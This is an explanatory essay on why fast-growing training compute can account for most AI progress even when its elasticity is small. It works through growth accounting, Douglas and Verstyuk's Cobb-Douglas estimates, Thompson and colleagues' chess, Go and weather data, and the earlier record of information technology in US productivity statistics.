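# Why fast growth in training compute can drive AI progress even when compute's long-run contribution is small

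## What does it mean to say that compute drove AI progress?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on people, who devise and test methods, and on computing power, or "compute", which is used to train and run models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until it performs its task well. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes for one model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The number of people doing AI research has also grown, but more slowly.

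Many accounts attribute most AI progress to compute. The best known is Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In its overview *AI scaling*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI models, also describes scale as the dominant factor. An earlier study of language models, summarised by Epoch AI, found that better algorithms had contributed less than increased compute over the previous decade.

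*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) also concludes that compute was the main driver of past AI progress, through Moore's law, the rough doubling every two years of the number of transistors on a chip and of the computing power that a dollar buys. Yet in the paper's model, a one per cent rise in the number of researchers raises research output by 0.8 per cent, while a one per cent rise in computing power raises it by only 0.2 per cent. These figures seem to conflict with the conclusion, because they give researchers four times the weight of compute.

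The two claims are compatible because they are answers to different questions. Explaining why requires a few distinctions and some terms from growth economics.

### Training, experiments and running models

AI companies use compute for the final training runs of the models they release, for experiments, and for inference, which means running finished models. *Experiment compute* is the compute researchers use to test ideas. It goes to small-scale trial runs, comparisons of methods, and models that are never released.

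The final training run takes a small part of the money spent on compute, though it gets most of the public attention. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went to final runs. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion more on inference that year. The OpenAI figures are uncertain because they rest on documents that the company showed investors before the year was over and on a guess about how it spread research costs across years. All these shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of computation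 than of spending.

Newer figures from Anthropic show a similar tilt towards research. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's stock-market filing that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of this, and that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Internal use is hard to classify, because a model that writes code for the company's own researchers is doing both inference and research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat inference for research as a separate input.

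Compute can improve AI by two routes. A larger training run gives a better model even if the methods stay the same, and more compute for experiments helps researchers find better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give each route its own term in their model. The main version treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms. They call this assumption contestable and adopt it partly to keep the mathematics simple; an appendix adds human researchers. When a study divides progress between "compute" and "algorithms", the share it credits to algorithms may therefore be partly due to experiment compute as well as to human researchers.

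Douglas and Verstyuk's compute variable is broader than any of these uses, since it covers the whole stock of computing hardware in the United States, after depreciation. They assume that AI research receives a constant fraction of that stock. Their estimate of 0.2 therefore covers more than training compute.

### Researchers and researcher-years

A similar ambiguity affects the human input. *Research labour* is the number of people working on AI research at a given time, while *researcher-years* add that number up over time. If a field employs 1,000 researchers in every year of a decade, its research labour stays constant while its researcher-years rise from 1,000 at the end of the first year to 10,000 at the end of the tenth. The running total also grows more slowly each year in percentage terms, by 100 per cent in the second year but only 11 per cent in the tenth.

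Whether to use headcount or researcher-years depends on the output being measured. Headcount suits the number of new ideas a field produces in a year, and researcher-years suit the knowledge it has accumulated. Comparing the growth of a running total for one input with the growth of a yearly figure for the other is misleading.

Neither measure accounts for how good the researchers are. Douglas and Verstyuk count Americans in the occupational category of computer systems analysts and computer scientists, and treat their average quality as constant, noting that wages in these jobs have kept a steady premium over the general wage since 1970. Which workers are counted matters at least as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies has recently grown two- to threefold a year, far faster than any broad occupational category, although these figures include people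 who do no research.

### Elasticities and growth rates

A *production function* is a rule for how much output any combination of inputs can produce. For example, it might give 50 useful results a year for 100 researchers with 1,000 chips, and it would also give a figure for 110 researchers with the same chips.

The *elasticity* of output with respect to an input is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.2, the figure in Douglas and Verstyuk, ten per cent more compute yields about two per cent more output. The elasticity depends heavily on how one measures output. Cunningham and colleagues obtain about 6.5 for training compute because their output is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. The 6.5 and the 0.2 therefore measure different quantities. We can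 judge whether an elasticity is large or small only by comparing it with the elasticity of another input to the same output.

Douglas and Verstyuk use the *Cobb-Douglas function*, the workhorse of this literature:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is compute, L is research labour, and A is productivity, which covers everything else that affects output. The exponent α is the *compute elasticity*, and 1−α is the labour elasticity. If α is 0.2, doubling compute multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and doubling labour multiplies it by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Doubling both doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. The elasticities stay the same whatever the mix of inputs, so the tenth doubling of compute still raises output by about 15 per cent even if nobody has hired another researcher. This is a strong assumption, equivalent to setting the *elasticity of substitution*,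 which measures how easily one input replaces another, to exactly one. If it is below one, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either can limit output.

The *log growth rate* of a quantity is the yearly change in its natural logarithm. A quantity that doubles every year has a log growth rate of 0.69. The rate is 0.35 if doubling takes two years and 0.07 if it takes ten. Training compute, which quadruples every year, has a rate of 1.39. This measure is convenient because when a quantity is the product of two others, its log growth rate is the sum of theirs.

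*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported an estimate that this requirement had halved roughly every eight months for language models. At that pace, a result that took eight units of compute takes one unit two years later.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses four times as much training compute as a year earlier, and its algorithms need only a third as much compute for the same result, effective compute has risen twelvefold. In natural logs, the two contributions add, so 1.39 + 1.10 ≈ 2.48. This calculation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that it often does not.

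### Three questions in one

Asking what mattered most for AI progress can mean asking which input's growth accounts for most past progress. An input's *growth contribution* is its elasticity multiplied by its log growth rate. An input with a weak effect can therefore account for most of a period's progress if it grew enormously while the other input barely grew. Douglas and Verstyuk are making this kind of historical claim when they call Moore's law dominant.

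A research manager might instead ask which input would raise output more if it increased by the same percentage now. The answer depends only on the elasticities, not on past growth. With elasticities of 0.8 for researchers and 0.2 for compute, ten per cent more researchers would raise output by 7.9 per cent, and ten per cent more compute would raise it by 1.9 per cent.

To compare the return per dollar, we also need to know how much is spent on each input. Suppose a company spends $75 million a year on research compute and $25 million on staff, and the elasticities are again 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for staff. Another million dollars buys 1.3 per cent more compute, which raises output by 0.27 per cent. The same million buys 4 per cent more staff, which raises output by 3.2 per cent, twelve times as much. The company should therefore move money from compute to staff until compute takes 20 per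 cent of the budget and staff 80 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues derive the general result that, under constant returns, a company that minimises its costs spends a share of its budget on each input equal to that input's elasticity.

Research compute takes up far more than 20% of actual budgets. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except inference. If these companies were minimising costs, the compute elasticity in their research would be around 0.6 to 0.75, several times Douglas and Verstyuk's 0.2.

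The gap is interesting because Douglas and Verstyuk also inferred their elasticity from shares of money. They took the share of value added that went to employees in the American scientific research and development industry in 2017 and assigned the rest to compute. That industry is much broader than AI, and a frontier AI company may rely more on compute. The company figures have faults too, since they count staff who do no research and include the final training run as well as experiments. It is also unclear whether the companies have found the cheapest mix of inputs. If they haven't, their spending reflects only what they believe each input is worth, as Cunningham and colleagues note. I would not treat 0.2 as a settled value for a modern AI laboratory.

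### Two meanings of "small in the long run"

The claim that compute's long-run contribution is small can mean that its elasticity is small. This describes the production function, not when compute's contribution to growth will decline. With an elasticity of 0.2, compute could keep supplying most of the growth in output as long as it kept growing much faster than labour.

The claim can also mean that compute's rapid growth has to end. Part of the recent growth came from shifting computing power towards AI, and AI's share of all computing cannot exceed 100 per cent. Douglas and Verstyuk use the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia as a rough indicator of that shift. It equalled 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022, and another sixfold rise would take it past 100 per cent. Similarly, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the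 world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they could raise their combined share at most three- to fivefold. After that, their combined compute could grow no faster than the world's supply.

Expanding the supply of compute takes money. Epoch AI observed in May 2026 that capital expenditure on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that producing compute faster would require dramatic economic changes. This doesn't establish when growth in compute will slow. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI uses Anthropic's building plans to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though sustaining recent growth rates takes exponentially more capital.

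The two meanings are independent. An input with an elasticity of 0.2 adds a good deal to growth while it quadruples every year, but even an input with an elasticity of 0.8 adds nothing once it stops growing. If compute stopped growing, past gains would remain, because companies would still have their chips and could keep training models and running experiments at the scale already reached. Further progress would have to come from the other inputs.

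## How can an input with a small elasticity dominate progress?

Economists divide the growth of an output among its inputs by growth accounting, a method that Robert Solow pioneered in 1957. It needs only elasticities and growth rates. For the Cobb-Douglas function, the first step is to take natural logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

ln Y = ln A + α ln K + (1−α) ln L

The next step is to differentiate with respect to time. The logarithm of a quantity changes at that quantity's log growth rate, g, so

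g_Y = g_A + α g_K + (1−α) g_L

Compute therefore contributes α g_K to output growth, labour contributes (1−α) g_L, and productivity growth contributes the remaining g_A. Economists can't observe productivity directly, so they calculate its growth as a residual, by subtracting the inputs' contributions from output growth.

Compute contributes more than labour when α g_K is larger than (1−α) g_L. If both inputs are growing, this gives a break-even rule:

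g_K / g_L > (1−α) / α

With α at 0.2, the right-hand side is 4, so compute contributes more than researchers if its log growth rate is more than four times theirs. The threshold rises to 9 when α is 0.1 and to 19 when α is 0.05. If the number of researchers is flat or falling, any growth in compute is enough.

### A worked example

Suppose α is 0.2, compute doubles every six months and the number of researchers grows by 10 per cent a year. The compute growth rate matches an estimate, quoted by Douglas and Verstyuk, for the training compute of milestone models between 2010 and 2022. The growth rate for researchers is only illustrative.

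| | Compute | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 300% | 10% |
| Log growth rate | 1.386 | 0.095 |
| Elasticity | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth contribution | 0.277 | 0.076 |
| Share of input-driven growth | 78% | 22% |

Together the two inputs raise output by about 42 per cent a year, and compute accounts for 78 per cent of that growth in log terms. Compute's log growth rate is 14.5 times the other input's, far above the break-even ratio of 4.

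Compute raises output more than researchers do because it doubles much more often, even though each doubling raises output by only 15 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for a doubling of researchers. If the number of researchers grows by 10 per cent a year, it takes 7.3 years to double. Compute doubles 14.5 times in that period, and the gains compound to a 7.5-fold rise in output, compared with a 1.74-fold rise from the extra researchers.

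The result depends on how much faster compute grows than the number of researchers. If both grew equally fast, compute would supply 20 per cent of input-driven growth, which is its elasticity. If compute doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, its share would be 48 per cent, just short of break-even. Faster hiring also reduces compute's share. If researchers doubled every year, the low end of the estimates for staff at leading AI companies, compute's share would be 33 per cent, even with compute doubling every six months. But if α were 0.6, the low end of the range implied by AI companies' budgets, the same growth rates would give compute 75 per cent.

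These shares are of input-driven growth, which excludes productivity growth. If productivity growth contributed as much as compute and researchers combined, compute's share in the first example would fall from 78 per cent of input-driven growth to 39 per cent of all growth. A claim that compute "accounts for most progress" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which of the two totals is meant.

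Compute's share of growth also depends on which inputs a model includes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, likewise assumes that compute doubles every six months. It sets the elasticity of research capacity with respect to compute at one half, so research capacity doubles every year. The equation has no term for human researchers, so compute supplies all the growth in research capacity by assumption.

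### Changing the scale of output

An elasticity of 0.2 sounds small, but the number depends on the units of output. Imagine that one analyst measures a field's output as Y and another reports Y². Whenever Y doubles, the second analyst's measure quadruples. Taking logarithms shows what happens to the elasticities:

ln Y² = 2 ln A + 2α ln K + 2(1−α) ln L

Both elasticities have doubled, from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 1.6, and so has output growth. In the example above, compute would contribute 0.555 and researchers 0.153, so compute's share would still be 78 per cent. Raising output to any other power would also leave the shares unchanged. More complicated transformations can make the elasticities vary over time, but at each moment they multiply both by the same factor, so they don't affect the shares either.

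If Cunningham and colleagues had raised *e* to a tenth of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than to the index itself, their elasticity for training compute would have been 0.65 instead of about 6.5. On either scale, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the labour elasticity on the original scale were 26, it would be four times the compute elasticity, the same ratio as 0.8 to 0.2, so the break-even value would again be 4.

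The ratio of the elasticities is therefore what matters, and we can infer very little from a small compute elasticity without knowing the labour elasticity. In Douglas and Verstyuk's model, the compute elasticity of 0.2 is informative because constant returns to scale fix the labour elasticity at 0.8.

The units used to measure an input can change its estimated contribution to progress. Suppose a laboratory spends the same amount on computing every year while the price of computation halves every two years, so its computing power doubles every two years. An analyst who measures compute in operations will find that it made a positive contribution, while one who measures it in dollars, without adjusting for the fall in price, will find no contribution and attribute the gain to productivity.

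### Five histories of computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured compute in operations for this reason. They collected records of performance and computing power in chess and Go, which they chose as indicators of progress in computing, and in weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, which they chose for their economic importance.

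Extra compute brings such small proportional gains in these applications partly because each improvement multiplies the computation needed. A chess program searches through possible sequences of moves. If each player has ten moves available, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million. A weather forecasting program divides the atmosphere into blocks, and doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced the width of its blocks from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016.

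Thompson and colleagues added computing power to a Cobb-Douglas function as a separate input with its own exponent. They did not estimate the effects of labour and other capital, reasoning that these had changed little compared with computing power. For example, the American weather agency had nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 and 11,000 in 2015, while the computing power it used for forecasting grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

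| Domain | Compute growth per year | Compute exponent | Variation explained (R²) | R² using changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 0.05 | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 95% | 0.05 | 49% | 24% |
| Weather forecasts | 51% | 0.02–0.04 | 73–94% | 0.4–37% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 70% | 0.11 | 85% | 18% |
| Protein folding | 145% | 0.04 | 87% | 95% |

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times as much compute raises measured performance by only 12 per cent. With the largest exponent, 0.11, the gain is 29 per cent. Thompson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that computing power grew fast enough to account for half or more of the improvement in these domains.

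Some entries are more reliable than others. The protein-folding figures come from only five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the team reviewed gave enough information about computing power. The estimated growth rate of 145 per cent has a standard error larger than the estimate. For oil, the team had hoped to compare four companies but kept only BP. They first removed the time trend from BP's drilling record, since finding oil gets harder as companies exhaust the easy sites, so the 85 per cent is a share of what remained.

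The exponents also depend on the scale used to measure performance. Chess uses Elo ratings, and only the difference between two ratings has meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change nothing about the games, but it would cut the exponent for a player now rated 2,000 from about 0.05 to 0.035. An equally natural measure of strength is the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues associate with a tenfold increase in compute multiply the odds by about four. On that scale the exponent is 0.6. Thompson and colleagues compare their exponents with the 0.25 to 0.4 that economists estimate for the effect of physical capital on national output, and infer that an extra unit of ordinary capital brings far more benefit. The comparison means little because the outputs are measured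 on unrelated scales.

### Chess, step by step

The chess data run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to the world computer championship of 2019. A growth contribution for chess needs two numbers, the gain per tenfold increase in compute and the number of tenfold increases per year. The first is 242 Elo. The second is 0.14, since 10^0.14 is 1.38, or growth of 38 per cent a year. Multiplying them gives

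242 × 0.14 ≈ 34 Elo a year

Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo a year. By this estimate, compute accounted for about 90 per cent of the improvement, and everything else contributed less than 4 Elo a year.

That is close to the 88 per cent of variation that compute explains in chess, but the two percentages measure different things. Variation explained, usually measured by R², depends on how widely the data scatter around a fitted line relative to their total scatter, whereas a growth contribution depends on the slope of the line and how far the input moved.

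Compute explains only 49 per cent of the variation in the strength of Go programs, because programs with similar computing power often differed widely in skill. Yet a tenfold increase in compute is associated with a gain of 246 Elo. Compute nearly doubled each year, growing by 0.29 orders of magnitude, which gives a gain of 71 Elo a year. Go programs improved by about 84 Elo a year, so by this calculation compute contributed around 85 per cent of the improvement, although the improvement figure covers a longer period than the compute figure.

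An input can also explain most of the variation in results while having only a small effect on them. Rosetta@home, a protein-folding project that uses volunteers' computers, ran its software with varying amounts of compute. Compute explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in the results, but a tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by less than one point on a scale of 100. As Thompson and colleagues acknowledge, the high R² is unsurprising, because nothing else was changing.

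### Algorithms that improved at the same time

The estimate of 34 Elo a year from compute would be sound if the slope of 242 measured the effect of compute alone. But chess programs also gained better methods for choosing which moves to examine and for judging positions over the same decades that compute grew. Because the regression has compute as its only input, its slope may include some of those gains.

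A made-up case shows how large the error could be. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute really adds only 100 Elo, and better algorithms add 20 Elo a year whatever the hardware. With compute growing by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, it adds 14 Elo a year, so ratings rise by 34 Elo a year in total. A regression of ratings on compute then gives a slope of 34/0.14, or 243 Elo per tenfold increase. That is almost exactly the slope Thompson and colleagues found, and R² would be close to 100 per cent, even though compute contributed only 14 of the 34 points.

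Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It also makes the chess calculation weaker evidence than it appears. When two quantities both rise steadily, the slope of one on the other is roughly the ratio of their yearly increases. Multiplying that slope by the yearly increase in compute gives nearly all of the yearly increase in performance, whatever caused it.

Direct evidence shows that algorithms mattered in chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 specialised processors to examine 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues cite a later test which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. They also cite evidence that hardware mattered, because old programs play much better on modern computers.

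Comparing changes rather than levels can reduce the bias. In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues test whether unusually large jumps in compute came with unusually large jumps in performance. In chess, the slope falls from 242 to 93 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 55, and R² falls to 3 per cent. At that slope, compute would account for 13 Elo a year, about a third of the improvement. For Go, the slope falls only from 246 to 209. It halves for BP, and of the five forecasting horizons, only the three-day forecast still shows a statistically significant effect.

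The lower chess figure is probably too low. The test requires extra compute to improve play immediately, but designers may need years to make full use of new hardware. Consecutive programs in the data also came from different teams, so much of the difference between them has nothing to do with compute, and errors in the compute figures would bias the slope towards zero. Deep Blue's engineers, planning their hardware in the 1990s, expected about 200 Elo from each tenfold increase in speed. At that rate, compute would have supplied 28 of the 37.6 Elo gained each year, or roughly three-quarters. Compute may well have been the largest source of progress in chess, but the plausible range for its share is much wider than the 88 per cent figure suggests.

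### The defence from experiments

Thompson and colleagues anticipate the objection that a correlation between two rising trends proves little, so they base their causal claim on experiments by practitioners. For instance, before the American weather agency buys a larger computer, its scientists can let a calculation normally limited to one hour run for two, to see whether twice the computing power would improve the forecast. The results inform the funding decision. Thompson and colleagues find such tests more convincing than the usual statistical methods, though they accept that economists will consider the approach unorthodox.

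Thompson and colleagues also point to spending as evidence that extra compute helped. Even after allowing for cheaper hardware, the owners of these systems spent far more on computing over time, in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. If extra compute had done nothing, they could have saved that money by buying newer machines of the same power. Thompson and colleagues note that chess after 1997 is a partial exception. The cost of the hardware fell once a machine had beaten Kasparov, and developers may have had less reason to prove that every increase in computing was worthwhile.

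Both arguments are good evidence that compute improves performance, but they don't show how much of the historical improvement came from compute, because the slopes come from comparing different programs in different years, while an experiment holds the program fixed. To estimate that share, one would put the effect size from the experiments into the growth-accounting equation.

The Rosetta@home results allow a rough version of this check. Running the same software with ten times the compute raised accuracy on the hardest proteins by about 0.3 points out of 100. Across the five systems in the main analysis, which predicted proteins of the same type, ten times the compute was associated with a gain of 6.7 points, more than twenty times as much. The five include AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which used new methods as well as more compute. Adding compute to an unchanged program therefore cannot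 explain most of the 6.7 points.

The rest can't be credited to algorithms alone. Software designed for modest computers may use large ones poorly, and AlphaFold's methods would have been of little use without a lot of compute. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they attribute progress to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Their result is best read as the joint contribution of compute and the algorithms that depended on it.

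The same difficulty arises with language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released only a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. A regression on compute alone has no term for such a saving. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses experiments on professional tasks done with AI assistance to estimate how fast the time per task falls each year and how much it falls with training compute. It treats the difference as algorithmic progress. The compute estimate may still be too high if the models with more compute also had better algorithms.

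Some algorithmic gains may be impossible to separate from compute, even in principle. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that 88 per cent of the efficiency gained from the innovations it examines, measured on a logarithmic scale, depends on the scale of training. A scale-dependent innovation saves a larger proportion of compute in a large training run than in a small one. Part of the gain therefore requires both the new method and the larger run, and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

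### The precedent of information technology

Economists have applied growth accounting to computers in the wider economy since before the current wave of AI, and their data include the slow-growing inputs that Thompson and colleagues left out. They usually take elasticities from income shares. This uses the same reasoning that links a cost-minimising company's budget to its elasticities, but also assumes competitive markets.

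Most of the cost of using a computer is its loss of value. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, calculated that a personal computer in 1997 had to earn 68 per cent of its value in a year. This included about 4 percentage points for the ordinary return on capital, 30 for depreciation and 34 for the fall in computer prices. Computers therefore earned a larger share of income than their small share of the capital stock would suggest, though still only 1.8 per cent in the late 1990s.

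| US nonfarm business | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income share of computer hardware | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Growth of hardware per year | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Contribution of hardware (points) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Contribution of all information-technology capital | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Contribution of other capital | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Contribution of hours worked | 1.15 | 0.82 | 1.51 |
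| Output growth per year | 3.13% | 2.82% | 4.90% |

Growth rates in the table are log growth rates multiplied by 100. In the late 1990s, hardware accounted for 1.8 per cent of income and contributed 0.62 points of the 4.90 per cent growth in output, about an eighth. Adding software and communication equipment raises the income share to 6.3 per cent and the contribution to 1.08 points, more than that of all the economy's factories, offices, vehicles and other machinery.

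Information technology still contributed less than labour. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that labour's share of income in American private business has averaged 65 per cent since 1950. At that share, information-technology capital would have had to grow about 10 times as fast as hours worked to match labour's contribution, but it grew only roughly seven times as fast.

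The comparison with other capital is closer in data that Thompson and colleagues cite from the Conference Board, a business research group. Information and communication technology had an income share 27 percentage points below that of other capital, but its services grew 7.5 times as fast, so the two contributed almost equally to growth. Those figures imply income shares of roughly 4 and 31 per cent.

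Fast growth had not been enough in earlier decades. In 1987 Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, explained why this should have surprised nobody. The stock of computers had grown by between 18 and 37 per cent a year since 1970, depending on the period, yet hardware had added only 0.16 points a year to output growth between 1970 and 1992. As late as 1993, computers made up just 2 per cent of the value of business equipment and structures. (The estimate of 0.28 points for 1974–90 in the later paper is higher partly because it counts computers by what they can produce rather than by their resale value.)

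Oliner and Sichel also warn in their 1994 paper that a suitable choice of base year can produce almost any share for computers in constant prices. Valuing recent purchases at the prices of an earlier year, when computing was expensive, makes them look enormous. Computers made up 17.8 per cent of business investment in 1993 at 1987 prices, but 7.6 per cent at the prices businesses actually paid. Growth accounting avoids this problem by using shares of current income as elasticities and adjusting for falling prices only in the growth rate.

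Even with good national statistics, economists who agreed that the stock of computers was growing very fast disagreed about how large its contribution was. For the late 1990s, Oliner and Sichel compare their estimate for hardware with 0.82 points from Karl Whelan, who assumed that computers stay fully productive until businesses scrap them, and 0.36 points from Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who used a broader measure of output and assumed that new equipment becomes productive only after a lag. Michael Kiley estimated a contribution of −0.27 points for 1985–98 because he subtracted the disruption businesses suffer when they install new systems.

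The contribution later shrank. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that using and producing information technology added 0.64 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour between 2004 and 2012, well below its contribution from 1995 to 2004. This was still more than a third of the total, because overall productivity growth had slowed. Jones and Tonetti show that computers' share of income also fell, to 3.0 per cent, after rising from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s. It fell despite the enormous increase in computing power, which suggests that an elasticity need not stay constant as an input grows.

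The American economy grew by an average of 2.33 per cent a year between 1997 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026). Computers and communication equipment contributed 0.22 percentage points of that growth, and software contributed another 0.20. Computer hardware alone added 0.12 points a year over the whole period but only 0.04 points a year between 2021 and 2024, when companies had already begun to build data centres for AI.

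Much larger figures for AI's effect on the economy usually measure something different from growth accounting. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that spending on AI added about 0.73 points to annualised growth of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. That estimate counts software, data centres, power infrastructure and computers when companies invest in them. Growth accounting counts the services that the equipment provides, so a data centre under construction adds to the Federal Reserve estimate but does not count in growth accounting until it is in use.

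## What do fifty years of AI data show once researchers are counted?

Thompson and colleagues left labour out of their estimates because it had changed so little compared with computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk include it in a January 2025 paper. They apply the Cobb-Douglas function to American data on computers and computer scientists since 1970 and compare the results with six measures of AI progress. In December 2025 the index EconPapers still listed the original version of the paper and showed no citations of it.

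### Measuring the two inputs

To measure compute, Douglas and Verstyuk start with what American businesses spend each year on computers and related equipment. They adjust for inflation and divide by the price of computing speed, in dollars per floating-point operation per second (FLOP/s). The result, I, is the computing power bought in that year. They then add up the purchases and subtract depreciation:

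K_t = (1 − δ_t) K_(t−1) + (1 − δ_t/2) I_t

Here K is the stock of computing power and δ is the yearly depreciation rate. New machines lose only half a year's depreciation, since businesses buy them throughout the year. If δ is 30 per cent, an old stock of 100 units shrinks to 70, purchases of 60 units add 51, and the new stock is 121.

Almost all the growth in K comes from falling prices rather than higher spending. Douglas and Verstyuk take these prices from a Wikipedia list of hardware costs and assume they changed at a constant percentage rate between entries, so the series shows long trends better than yearly movements.

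Their labour category, "computer systems analysts and computer scientists", is a poor match for AI research. It comes from IPUMS USA's *OCC1990*, which makes jobs comparable between censuses and uses categories that Meyer and Osborne (2005) drew up in *Proposed Category System for 1960-2000 Census Occupations*. They grouped computer scientists with database and network administrators, and put programmers and software engineers in a separate category. The series therefore includes people who maintain office networks but may leave out software engineers who build AI models. Researchers are also a very small part of the wider computing workforce. Beckhusen (2016), in *Occupations in Information Technology*, counted 15,580 computer and information research scientists in 2014, or 0.35 per cent of workers in American computer occupations.

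Douglas and Verstyuk accept that both series are too broad, but argue that this does no harm if AI's share of each stays constant. Suppose AI research uses a fraction φ of all computing power. Then

(φK)^0.2 = φ^0.2 × K^0.2

and the constant φ^0.2 becomes part of productivity, A. The same reasoning applies to labour.

The argument fails if the shares change, and AI's share of the labour category probably changed. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data*, the number of database administrators rose from 4,208 to 78,830 between 1990 and 2000, and the number of network and computer systems administrators from 32,463 to 199,583. That growth reflects the spread of office computers and the internet more than any expansion of AI research. The geography doesn't match either, because the inputs are American while the papers,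 patents and benchmark results come from all over the world.

### Six measures of progress

| Output | What it measures | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Publications per year in the "artificial intelligence" category of Web of Science | 26 | 0.88 |
| Patents | Patents per year that match "artificial intelligence" in the Espacenet database | 25 | 0.93 |
| Chess | Elo rating of the leading program at the end of each year | 22 | 0.79 |
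| Language modelling | Skill at predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard set of texts | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification | Share of ImageNet pictures with the right label among a model's top five guesses | 12 | 0.66 |
| Aggregate index | Combined progress on thousands of benchmarks | 14 | 0.73 |

Douglas and Verstyuk built the aggregate index from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset on the website Papers With Code. The index rises whenever a model beats a previous record. The size of the rise depends on the size of the improvement, the number of results submitted for that benchmark, and the number of records broken that day compared with the number of benchmarks added over the past year. Because the index keeps adding new benchmarks, it has no upper limit, unlike an image classifier's accuracy, which cannot exceed 100 per cent.

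The index depends on how each benchmark reports its results. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent. If the benchmark reports accuracy, the formula records an improvement of 5.6 per cent. If it reports the error rate, which has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent, the formula records an improvement of 50 per cent.

### Taking the elasticity from wages

Douglas and Verstyuk did not estimate the compute elasticity of 0.2 from any of these data. Estimating it by regression could give a biased value, since managers may hire staff and buy computers because they expect research to go well. The regression would then attribute to those inputs gains that came from higher productivity.

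The paper instead sets α using income shares in the American scientific research and development industry, where employees received about 80 per cent of value added in 2017, leaving 0.2 for α. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives about 0.45. Once α is set, only the average level of A has to be estimated for each output. The best feature of this method is that the data could easily have contradicted the model, because changing A's average level moves the predicted line up or down without altering its slope.

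The 20 per cent is still a rough guide to compute's contribution to AI research. It covers every input other than labour, including energy, so Douglas and Verstyuk describe 0.2 as a possible upper bound. But value added excludes what a company buys from other companies. If a laboratory rents its computers from a cloud provider, the rent counts as a purchase, and none of that compute appears in the 20 per cent.

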